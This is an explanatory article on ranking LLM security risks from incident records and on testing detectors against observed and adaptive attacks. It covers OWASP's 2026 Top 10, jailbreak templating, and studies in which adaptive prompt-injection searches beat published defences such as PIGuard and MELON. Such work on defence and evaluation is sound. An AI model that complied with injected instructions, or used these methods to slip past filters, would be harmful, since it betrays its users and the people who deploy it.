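One reviewer then labelled 1,200 of the records, and the project hand-checked 323 of the models' classifications. Based on these checks, the estimated precision, or share of records in a category that belong there, was 93% for both prompt injection and supply chain attacks. It was 13% for weaknesses in vector databases, which let a model search documents by meaning.

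### Correcting for sorting errors

Counts from a sorter like this need correcting. If the sorter puts 100 records in a category and its precision is 80%, only 80 belong there. It will also have missed some that belong. Recall is the share of the relevant records that the sorter finds, so if recall is 50%, those 80 are half of the true total, which is 160. In general,

$$\text{true count} \approx \frac{\text{observed count} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

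*Disease misclassification in electronic healthcare database studies* (Bollaerts, Rekkas and colleagues, 2020) derives the same formula for counting patients and applies it to two studies. In one, a search of Ottawa health records flagged 185 children as having a type of bowel blockage. The search had a precision of 72.4% and a recall of 89.3%, which gives a corrected count of 150. In the other, a search at a Salt Lake City hospital flagged 219 cases of pneumonia with a precision of 80.8% and a recall of 65.1%, which gives a corrected count of 272.

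Both results match the true number of cases because the error rates came from the same patients. Bollaerts and colleagues warn that error rates measured on one population may be wrong for another.

The correction lowered the first count because recall was higher than precision, and raised the second because recall was lower than precision. Low precision on its own always lowers a count, but Lambros and Wilson write that categories with low precision get large upward corrections. At 13% precision, only 13 of every 100 records in a category belong there, and the corrected count exceeds 100 only if recall is below 13%.

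The statement also conflicts with a later passage in the same analysis, which explains that a category with 30% precision appears to contain more incidents than it does. This mistake in the explanation doesn't show that the calculated ranks are wrong. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) shows the usual effect of low precision. A language model put too many of 2,977 British police logs into an "uncertain" category, and correcting for this reduced the category's share from 17.3% to 5.7%.

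A count can also be right by accident. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that the language model Zephyr flagged 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, which was exactly the true share. But it had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones, and the two errors cancelled out. A team that needed only a total could have used this result, but one that wanted examples to test against would have found that almost a third of the flagged tweets were harmless.

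Lambros and Wilson used a more elaborate version of the correction. It draws thousands of plausible values for each error rate and produces a range of possible ranks for each risk. The ranges often span ten places or more because many of the error rates are uncertain.

Some of those error rates are assumptions. The project did not measure precision on AIAAIC's records, so the model assumes an average of 50%. The project also did not directly measure recall on those records for 16 of the 20 risks, so the model assumes about 1%. Under the basic formula, these two assumptions turn one news story into an estimate of about 50 incidents. Such assumptions could move a risk far up the ranking on very little evidence.

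### Where the experts and the records disagree

Lambros and Wilson measured agreement between the two rankings with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The experts' ranking and the ranking from the records may therefore agree moderately or not at all. The comparison covers 17 of the 20 risks, because the other three could not be ranked reliably from the records.

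The five largest disagreements are in the table below, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank from the records | Explanation given in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) | Defences stop many attacks |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) | AIAAIC has many such stories; the category overlaps with others |
| Poisoning an agent's stored memory | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) | Too new to have produced many reports |
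| Attacks through MCP tools | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) | Too new to have produced many reports |
| Using a language model as a weapon | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) | Broad category that includes deepfakes |

Prompt injection's low rank received the most attention. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that OWASP said prompt injection would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts alone. But after correction, any rank from 4th to 18th is plausible, so the records barely narrow down its rank.

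Misinformation has a much narrower range, but its high rank is weak evidence of attacks, because a chatbot can confidently give a wrong answer without an attacker being involved. The categories also overlap. A deepfake video made to mislead voters could count as misinformation, as use of AI as a weapon, or as an attempt to get past a safety filter with video.

Lambros and Wilson's explanation for the size of the weapon category doesn't fit the numbers. The sorter put 863 records there, and they attribute this to deepfakes, disinformation and similar abuse. AIAAIC supplied only 342 records in total, so at least 521 of the 863 must have come from databases of software flaws. Those databases rarely describe deepfakes, so many of the records may be in the wrong category.

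### What the records actually count

OWASP (2026) quoted Wilson in its announcement of the new list as saying that the project had tested expert opinion against "thousands of real-world incidents". About 95% of the labelled records came from vulnerability databases, so most of them describe flaws rather than attacks. A flaw usually gets one record, regardless of whether or how often criminals have exploited it. The ranking from the records therefore mostly reflects which kinds of flaw people find and publish.

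This suggests that prompt injection may also rank low because people seldom file a record for a general weakness, even if attacks are common and often succeed.

The final labels also aren't an independent check on the models, because the reviewer saw the models' answers before settling on them. The reviewer first labelled each of the 1,200 records without seeing those answers. These first labels differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, or on about 900 records if that rate covers them all. The final labels differed on only 553, so in roughly 350 cases the reviewer apparently switched to the models' answer, which may have been right. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that relying on a single reviewer is the analysis's main limitation.

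The analysis is also inconsistent about records that fit none of the 20 risks. According to one part, the models' consensus put 2,394 records in this group. According to another, the original sorter put no records in it, although about 38% of the reviewed records belonged there. Both can be true only if the project used two different sorters, and then it is unclear which one produced the ranking.

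The original sorter's order closely matched the order from the reviewer's labels, with a correlation of 0.918, which is evidence that sorting errors didn't change the order much. Both orders come from the same collection, so comparing them can't show whether the records represent real attacks. Lambros and Wilson present the ranking as robust because four "frontier" models failed to beat the original sorter, but three of the four (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) had originally sorted the records, and all four date from 2024 or 2025.

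In a separate check, the models sorted 46 AI agent incidents that another OWASP group had already labelled, but reproduced only 26% of that group's labels.

### The 2026 Top 10

The final ranking combines the experts' vote and the records on a common scale, with three-quarters of the weight on the vote and one quarter on the records. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists the published ranking and the changes since 2025.

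| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools or permissions than it needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | An outside component is malicious or flawed |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the model or its data |
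| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Users can run up excessive computing costs |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The model gives convincing but false answers |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users can extract the model's hidden instructions |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The database that the model searches is flawed |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it |

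The project's leaders told ReversingLabs that they favoured the vote because one unusual year of data could otherwise override practitioners' judgement. That concern is reasonable, but the weights are a choice, not a measure of how reliable each source is, and they strongly affect the ranking. On ranks alone, prompt injection scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75 and misinformation scores 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 2 = 10.25, where a lower score means a higher priority. Misinformation would overtake prompt injection if the records had more than about 55% of the weight.

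About 29 people voted in the survey that ranked the risks, although OWASP credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the list. That vote alone determined the positions of three of the ten entries (poisoning, unbounded consumption and vector weaknesses). The rise of unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth therefore isn't evidence that such incidents have become more common.

OWASP combines votes and data differently in its older list of risks to web applications. For *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), companies contributed test results for more than 2.8 million applications. OWASP measured the share of tested applications with each weakness, counting an application once whether it had four instances or 4,000. It used the data to fill eight of the ten places and allowed a survey to fill the other two, because it can take years before companies can test for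 a new weakness reliably.

This method still measures flaws rather than attacks, but it has a known total, which the language model records lack. It also lets readers see which entries depend on opinion. A team making its own list could do the same by ranking most attacks by priority score and reserving a few places for attacks that its engineers fear but have no data on.

### When a well-defended risk looks rare

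The new Top 10, as quoted by Coker, explains prompt injection's low incident count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that attackers try prompt injection 10,000 times against products that stop 99.9% of attempts, and another attack 100 times against products that stop 70%. Prompt injection then causes 10 incidents and the other attack causes 30. If companies removed their defences and half of the injections succeeded, prompt injection would cause 5,000 incidents.

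The low count of prompt injection incidents still helps in deciding what to improve next. If another attack has a higher count, does as much harm per incident and is as easy to fix, improving the defences against it would prevent more harm. But the low count is a poor reason to cut existing defences against prompt injection. Experts may rank prompt injection first because they are considering the harm it would cause without those defences, while incident records show only the harm that still occurs with them in place.

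But this explanation fits almost any evidence. People could take many incidents as evidence that prompt injection is dangerous, and few incidents as evidence that the defences are working. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that this is a general problem. No observation can prove that a system is secure, because an attack may not have happened yet, so no observation can refute the claim that a particular defence is necessary. Herley had used a six-character, lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't disprove the claim that such a password will be guessed.

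Herley concludes that new evidence can add defences to the list but never remove them, and that people end up ranking defences by comparing assumptions. This could easily happen with the Top 10, because someone could attribute a low count for any risk on it to strong defences.

The count of prompt injection incidents may also be low partly because there have been few serious attempts. Few of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages tried to steal data, although emails and private documents may contain more that do.

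A team can test the explanation on its own product by making a prediction with a time limit, since Herley's argument applies to predictions without one. It could predict, for example, that at least 50 injection attempts will reach its assistant in the next three months, and that at least a fifth will work on a test copy with the defences switched off. If the team checks its logs carefully and finds only two attempts, or if nearly all the attempts fail on the unprotected copy, the defences aren't the main reason for the low count.

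## Turning observed attacks into tests

Once a team has used its priority score to choose which attacks to work on, it needs tests it can rerun whenever the detector changes. The example below is a test suite for a logo-based phishing detector, with invented results. The team starts with 100 phishing pages that analysts or customers reported between January and September. Many are near-copies, so there are only 50 distinct designs. The team first sets aside the 20 designs first seen since July for a final check, then builds the suite from the 30 older ones.

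### 1. Describe the change exactly

The team should record both the attacker's strategy, such as blurring a page's logo to evade detection, and the exact change, such as a blur with a radius of three pixels on a logo 120 pixels wide. Engineers need the exact change to reproduce the attack in a test, and they can use the strategy to choose other changes to try. It also helps to note anything else odd about the page, because the detector may have missed it for a reason other than the logo.

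To turn a jailbreak into a test, testers separate the reusable wording from the harmful request. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) did this for about 3,900 jailbreaks from 2023, leaving a slot in each where a tester can insert any request. Only about 900 of the 3,219 prompts labelled as jailbreaks in one existing collection were usable. Many of the others were duplicates or long role-play stories that worked for a single purpose.

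### 2. Save the original

A saved page includes details the analyst didn't notice, so the team should keep its code, images, screenshot and address, along with the detector's output. It has to do this quickly because phishing pages disappear. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025), in *PhreshPhish*, collected phishing pages within minutes of a report. They used a real browser and varied its apparent location, since some phishing pages show harmless content to automated visitors. They also removed takedown notices, which would otherwise have stayed in the dataset labelled as phishing and made a detector that correctly ignored them appear to miss attacks.

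If the original page is gone, the team can rebuild it from the report but should label it as a reconstruction. In the example, the team has full copies of 24 of the older designs and rebuilds the other six. If the detector does much better on the rebuilt pages than on the copies, the reports probably left out something important.

### 3. Generate variants

The team makes ten variants of each older design, 300 in total. It can generate them by writing a program that applies fixed rules, such as blurring the logo at five strengths, or by asking a language model for new versions.

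Rules make it easy to see what caused a failure, because each variant can differ from the original in only one way. But they also tend to produce many variants of the kinds that are easy to program. Rotated logos made up 20% of the visible changes that Ji and colleagues tested. Pages with the logo removed fooled every detector more often than pages with a rotated logo, but they made up less than 2%. A team should therefore report results for each strategy separately, because an average over all variants mostly reflects how many of each kind the team made.

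A language model can add variety by rewriting the text and rearranging the layout. It may also change several things at once, refuse the task or spoil the imitation. For example, the generated pages in *PhishGen* rarely had the right logo. The team can sensibly use rules for images and a language model for wording, and should save the model's version and instructions. It should also keep results for real and generated attacks apart, because one kind can be easier to handle than the other, as Lee and colleagues found with disguised text.

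### 4. Check that each variant still works as an attack

A variant that no longer serves the attacker's purpose shouldn't count as a miss. For malware, the team has to confirm that the program still runs and does its damage. To test a jailbreak prompt, Piet and colleagues inserted ten harmful requests of different kinds into it and counted it as working if the model's answers contained at least five kinds of harm. Requiring several kinds excludes prompts that produce the same harmful story whatever the user asks.

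Phishing pages have to fool people and disguised words have to stay readable, so people should check both. In *NoisyHate*, five crowd workers compared each disguised sentence with the original. They rejected more than 30% of the disguises that dropped letters or used special characters, but only about 11% of those that used capitals to spell a second word, such as "repubLIEcans".

The workers also had to click on the disguised word, and the researchers removed 413 of the 2,120 sentences because workers failed to find it. This screens out careless workers, but it may also discard disguises that people read without noticing, which could be among the best. For a phishing page, a better test is to show it briefly and ask which company it belongs to.

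In the example, people couldn't identify the company in 60 of the 300 variants, mostly because the blur was too strong. The detector missed 110 of the 300, or 37%, but 50 of those misses were among the 60 unrecognisable pages. It missed 60 of the 240 valid variants, or 25%.

### 5. Add harmless look-alikes

A detector that blocked every page with a blurred logo would do very well on the suite so far, so the team adds genuine pages that resemble the attacks. These include pages with low-resolution or seasonal logos, news stories that show a company's logo, and shops that let customers log in through another company. Dalton and colleagues found harmless pages by searching Google for the most imitated brands. They also used anonymised browsing data from more than six million people, which better reflects what users normally visit. The team should report false alarms separately for look-alikes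 and ordinary pages, because the look-alikes are chosen to be difficult.

The harmless pages should be collected in the same way as the phishing pages. For *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) took malware and harmless files from different collections. In a pilot, the year in each file's creation date alone ranked a random malware file correctly against a random harmless one 83% of the time. They removed the dates so that their detectors couldn't use this shortcut. A phishing detector could use a similar shortcut if all the phishing screenshots came from one browser and all the genuine ones from another.

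The proportion of attacks in the test also matters. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls an unrealistic proportion "spatial bias". Dalton and colleagues made versions of their benchmark in which between 0.05% and 5% of the pages were phishing. Suppose a detector catches 95% of phishing pages and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. If 5% of pages are phishing, about 83% of its alerts are correct, but if 0.05% of pages are phishing, fewer than 5% of its alerts are correct.

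### 6. Run the whole system

The team runs every test twice, once on the logo model alone and once on the full product. The first run helps engineers find the fault, and the second shows whether users would have seen the page.

| Result for the logo model | Blocked by the product | Sent to an analyst | Missed by the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the logo (110 variants) | 100 | 0 | 10 |
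| Did not recognise it (130 variants) | 50 | 30 | 50 |

The logo model failed on 130 of the 240 valid variants, but other checks stopped 80 of those 130 or sent them to an analyst. The product also missed ten pages whose logos the model had recognised, because the pages had a QR code instead of the login form that the detector checks for. Even with a perfect logo model, the product would still miss at least those ten pages.

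### 7. Hold back the newest incidents

If the team chose its final check at random from all 50 designs, some of the suite's attacks would be newer than those in the check. The result would show how well the detector handles attacks from the same period, but the team needs to know how well it will handle future attacks. Splitting the incidents by date comes closer to measuring that.

Attacks can change enough within months to make a detector less effective. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data and tested it on the next nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Their timeline is partly simulated, because they chose 3,000 of the prompts according to votes on a jailbreak-sharing website. Scores on *AndroTruth* (2025), a set of Android malware built from experts' technical reports, were also much lower when the data was split by year instead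 of at random. But the earliest splits left less data for training, which probably explains part of the drop.

Other detectors have continued to work well on newer cases. The scam-page detector in *PP3D* (2025) caught 97.8% of attacks collected well after its training data, with false alarms on 1% of harmless pages. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for finding flaws in OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on a user's own computer. They based the rules on 229 vulnerability records published before April 2026, then tested them once on 217 newer ones. With the code-analysis tool CodeQL, the rules found 79% of the older flaws and 75% of the newer ones.

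This is good evidence that the rules weren't just matching old flaws, but all the records came from one project within three and a half months. The test was also lenient, because an alert anywhere in a file that the fix later changed counted as a success. When the researchers ran the rules on OpenClaw's current code and checked 50 alerts, 44 were false, which a suite made only of known flaws would not have revealed.

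Newer attacks aren't necessarily a different kind of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested network intrusion detectors on laboratory traffic. One detector caught 99.8% of attacks of known types when tested on traffic from later in each recording, but on average only 37% of attacks of a type left out of its training. The phishing team should therefore also check which of its newer designs use a strategy that the older ones didn't.

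A team should date an attack by when someone first saw it, although the attack may be older. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, found that the creation dates stored in Windows programs were often unreliable, in harmless files as well as malware. None of their models could predict when files first appeared well enough to put them in a useful order. First sightings can also be late. Earlier research they cite found that antivirus companies may see a file 100 days before it reaches VirusTotal.

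The team should also set the detector's threshold before it looks at the newer incidents, and report the false alarm rate it actually gets. Basciano and colleagues aimed for a rate of 1% on their earlier data and got 1.45% on the test files. Once the team has used the held-back incidents to choose a fix, those incidents are no longer a fair test, and the team needs newer ones.

### Malware that antivirus products first missed

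*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset that includes real attacks that got past existing defences. It contains 3.2 million files that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. Files from the first 52 weeks are for training, and those from the last 12 are for testing. The dataset also has a separate "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files. None of VirusTotal's roughly 70 antivirus products flagged these files at first, but five or more unrelated products did when VirusTotal scanned them again at least 30 days later.

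A standard malware classifier caught 94.5% of the malware in the ordinary test set with a 1% false alarm rate. Joyce and colleagues compared its performance on the ordinary and challenge sets using roughly its average precision as its threshold drops to catch more malware, where a perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.57 on the challenge set.

That comparison exaggerates the difference. Malware makes up half of the ordinary test set, but only about 2% of the files when the challenge set is combined with the same 303,000 harmless files. The lower proportion alone reduces precision. A fairer comparison is with 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data. The classifier scored 0.90 on these, although they made up less than 1% of the files in that test. The challenge files were therefore much harder to detect than ordinary malware from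 new families.

A hard test set can also change which model looks better. On ordinary Android malware, a classifier trained only on Android files scored 0.99 and one trained on all file types scored 0.97. On the 256 Android files in the challenge set, the Android-only classifier scored 0.24 and the other scored 0.76. The Android-only classifier still did better on another measure, which is less sensitive to false alarms when attacks are rare, so a team would need to compare the classifiers at the threshold it plans to use.

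The challenge set excludes malware that no antivirus product flagged in the second scan, because those files count as harmless. It also tests detectors on difficult files more than on new ones, because its files come from all 64 weeks. Raff and Kapoor found that only 605 of its 4,868 Windows files were newer than the training data. A team that wants to know how its detector handles new, evasive malware should report results for those 605 separately.

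### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a detector misses a share p of attacks. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation works when p is small. If 300 tests produce no misses, the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate is under about 1%. A single miss would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

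The rule requires independent tests, and 300 variants of one template aren't independent. If the detector recognises something they all share, such as a line of text, it will catch all 300 for the same reason. The result may support a claim about that template, but it says almost nothing about other phishing pages. A common approximation for the number of independent tests is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

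where m is the number of variants per design and ρ measures how similar the results are within a design, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 1, 300 variants of one design count as a single test. Even if ρ is only 0.1, they count as about ten.

The team's 240 valid variants average eight per design. If a later version of the detector caught them all, the bound would be 1.25% for unrelated results within each design, about 5.6% for ρ = 0.5, and 10% for identical results within each design. The team can't estimate ρ from a run without misses, so it should use an estimate from an earlier run or count designs instead of variants.

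Large published collections can shrink in the same way. The table shows the bound a clean result would support if every test counted separately, and the bound if each group of related tests counted once.

| Collection | Tests | Groups | Bound, counting tests | Bound, counting groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine pages used by Ji and colleagues | 2,500 | 100 websites | 0.12% | 3% |
| Altered logos paired with lookalike addresses, Ji and colleagues | 78,390 | 110 companies | 0.004% | 2.7% |
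| Jailbreaks sampled from a website by Piet and colleagues | 3,000 | 76 jailbreaks | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| Web prompt injections from the 54 commonest templates | about 14,600 | 54 templates | 0.02% | 5.6% |

The last row uses the collection from Khodayari and colleagues. Counting groups is cautious because results within a group can differ. Near-copies can also be hard to spot. Basciano and colleagues grouped malware files with identical program code and kept one from each group, reducing the set from 57,293 files to 11,562. Dalton and colleagues dropped test pages that were too similar to any page in the training data, because criminals build many sites from the same kit.

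The bound also applies only to attacks like the ones in the suite. The phishing team chose pages that its detector had missed or that were hard for it to detect, so the 25% miss rate is useful for comparing versions of the detector but not for estimating how many phishing pages reach users.

### Signs that the suite is misleading

The team now changes the detector and runs everything again.

| Test | Before the change | After the change |
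|---|---|---|
| Older designs missed | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Valid variants of older designs missed | 60 of 240 | 0 of 240 |
| Newer designs missed | 6 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Genuine look-alikes blocked | 4 of 1,000 | 31 of 1,000 |

The detector has become much better at catching old attacks, but hardly any better at catching new ones. With only 20 newer designs, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%, so the drop from six misses to five means little. The gap between old and new designs is unlikely to be chance, because if the two groups were equally difficult, all five misses would fall among the newer designs less than 1% of the time. The team has probably taught the detector to recognise particular pages.

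Perspective similarly seems to have learned to recognise published ways of disguising toxic words, while other ways still worked. *NoisyHate* reports that its toxicity score for one comment containing "idiiot" rose from 0.20 in earlier research to 0.88 by 2022.

The team then generates 300 stronger variants to find new weaknesses, and the detector misses many of them. But people recognise the company in only 165, compared with 240 of the first batch. More of the misses now occur because the program has ruined the page, so the team should limit how strongly it alters pages before counting any more failures.

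False alarms have also risen, from 0.4% to 3.1% of look-alikes. The detector may now be treating any unusual logo as an attack, which would explain the perfect score on older designs. The team should raise the threshold until false alarms return to 0.4%, then recount the misses. If most of the improvement disappears, the team could have got the same result by lowering the old detector's threshold.

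## Testing for attacks that no report describes

The newer incidents that the phishing team held back were still attacks that someone had noticed. A detector can pass every test built from such attacks but fail against a method that nobody has tried yet or one that works so well that nobody has noticed it.

### The case against relying on past attacks

Tests based on reports of attacks may already be out of date, because the reports arrive late. One family of jailbreaks, for example, took months to spread from Discord to Reddit.

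Attackers also adapt to fixes. Spammers moved their text into images once filters could recognise misspelt words. As a team gets better at stopping the attacks in its records, attackers have less reason to repeat them.

A new product has no records of real attacks. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser has an agent mode in which a model reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes the agent as a higher-value target than earlier features. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI built an automated attacker from language models and trained it to find weaknesses before criminals did.

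Rare attacks can matter more than common ones. In the earlier invented example, blurred and missing logos together cost $37,000 a month, or $444,000 a year. Suppose a payment assistant has a 10% chance each year of an attack that costs $20 million. The expected loss is $2 million a year, but three years of records would have a 73% chance of containing no such attack.

Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume a skilled attacker who knows how the defence works, mainly because a defence that holds against such an attacker should also hold against less capable ones using the same kind of attack. Passing a test made of old attacks gives no such assurance.

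### Twelve published defences, retested

The strongest evidence for this view comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study that retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each defence with methods that revised attempts based on earlier results, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

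The prompt injection tests used 80 cases from the AgentDojo benchmark and a program that could make up to 800 attempts per case. The table shows the results for agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Median attempts before success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
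| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The fixed attack's results did not predict the adaptive results well. For example, the fixed attack never worked on an undefended agent built on GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. PIGuard resisted attacks best of the defences in the table, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

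The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Together, the participants beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, so beating every scenario depended on having many people try.

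The study left out one type of defence, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. This design would have made the attacks fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such agents can do fewer kinds of task, but the study gives no reason to avoid them for tasks they can do well enough.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on agents built on two small open models. For an undefended agent and each of seven defences, it recorded the success rates of the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. The gap on Llama-3.1-8B was 11.5 points, making the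 average across the two models 15.8 points.

The results for the fixed and adaptive attacks aren't directly comparable. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks were too expensive to run on that many, so the researchers chose 40 cases in which a fixed attack had already worked when the agent had no defence.

Results for the undefended agent give a rough check on how much the choice of cases matters. On Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks succeeded against it 33% of the time and adaptive ones 32%, averaged over all the attacks rather than taking the best one. The average rose from 3% to 34% with PIGuard and from 4% to 21% with MELON. The choice of cases therefore probably explains little of the rise for these two defences, which had looked among the best on fixed attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had looked worse, and their rates barely changed.

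Training on more varied attacks made a defence by He and colleagues more effective against adaptive attacks. The version trained only on fixed attacks failed in 50% of cases against one of the strongest of these. The failure rate fell to 17.5% with training on a varied set of generated attacks, and to 7.5% when the researchers also rewarded the model for checking its actions against the user's request. All six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against the final version, on both models. But 7.5% is three of 40 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%, and the researchers were testing their own defence.

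### Which systems face attackers like these

The usual reply is that most observed attackers have much less time, feedback and skill than the attackers in these tests. Participants in the competition could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded, and the search program received the filters' confidence scores, but a phisher sees neither. Most of the injections found on the web were also simple, and few of the people who shared jailbreaks kept revising them.

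Even in the competition, most individual attempts failed. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, and the highest published rate was 44%, against the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash with Spotlighting. *The Attacker Moves Second* still recommends keeping filters as one layer of defence because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. Raff and colleagues similarly argue that most companies should rely on protections that are cheaper than robust models.

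This reply is strong for a private phishing detector but much weaker for a product that anyone can buy. An attacker can open an account with the same email assistant as the victim, practise on it for weeks and then send the victim one message that works. Blocking people who make repeated attempts on the victim's account won't prevent this. The attacker may not need much skill either, since the search program typically needed 13 to 110 attempts when it succeeded, and criminals already sell tools for writing injections.

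Attacks are much more likely to succeed when they can be repeated. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface with no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked, so the same model needs different amounts of testing in different products.

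Models released later in 2026 resist injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a July benchmark in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt on Sol worked 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, so some scenarios were probably much harder than others. A team that estimates the success rate of repeated attacks from single attempts could therefore be badly wrong.

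The Decoder reports that Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. By the 3/n rule, this result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% for attacks of the kind tested. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

Skilled, persistent attackers are most likely to target systems that they can practise against in private and that offer a large reward. These include antivirus products, identity checks that protect money, and agents that can make payments or read confidential files. They also include models that many companies build on, because an attack that works on one company's product may work on the others.

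### Estimating what the record misses

A team can estimate how often it will meet a new strategy from the strategies it has seen only once. Suppose it has recorded 200 incidents, including attacks it blocked, and 18 strategies appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is

$$P(\text{next incident uses an unseen strategy}) \approx \frac{\text{strategies seen once}}{\text{incidents}} = \frac{18}{200} = 9\%$$

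This works because the chance that the next incident uses a new strategy is about the same as the chance that an incident picked at random from the 200 uses a strategy missing from the other 199. The strategy will be missing only if the team had seen it once, which is true of 18 of the 200 incidents. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while working on German Enigma ciphers, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012).

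On average the estimate is slightly too high, by at most 1/n, or half a percentage point for 200 incidents. Its random error is larger. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62/n, which here means a typical error of up to 5.6 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 4% or 14%. The bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) guarantees only that the estimate is within 36 percentage points of the true figure, at 95% confidence.

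A single example of a strategy may also be too little to test with. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to strategies with too few examples. If ten strategies appeared exactly twice, the chance that the next incident uses a strategy seen only once so far is about 2 × 10/200, or 10%. Together with the 9% for unseen strategies, this means about a fifth of future incidents would use a strategy for which the team has at most one example.

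The answer depends on what counts as a strategy. If every blur radius were a separate strategy, nearly all strategies would appear only once. For failures in general, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a failure as new if the existing fixes wouldn't prevent it.

### Why attackers and reporters break its assumptions

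The estimate treats incidents as independent draws from a source that doesn't change, but attackers change their methods when a fix stops them. The chance of a new strategy may therefore jump just after the team has calculated it. Li and colleagues point out that past draws can't help predict the next one if the source can change arbitrarily. Their method relies on the assumption of a fixed pattern of use, in which the chance of a new failure can only fall as testers find more failures.

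In software testing, a fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs to find crashes. Some fuzzers use earlier results to choose new inputs, so they can progress faster than forecast. *STADS* (2018) used statistics to forecast how much of an image library's code a fuzzer would reach. Ten minutes into the run, the forecast for the 15-minute mark was 71.7%, but the fuzzer reached 83.3% because it had adapted its search.

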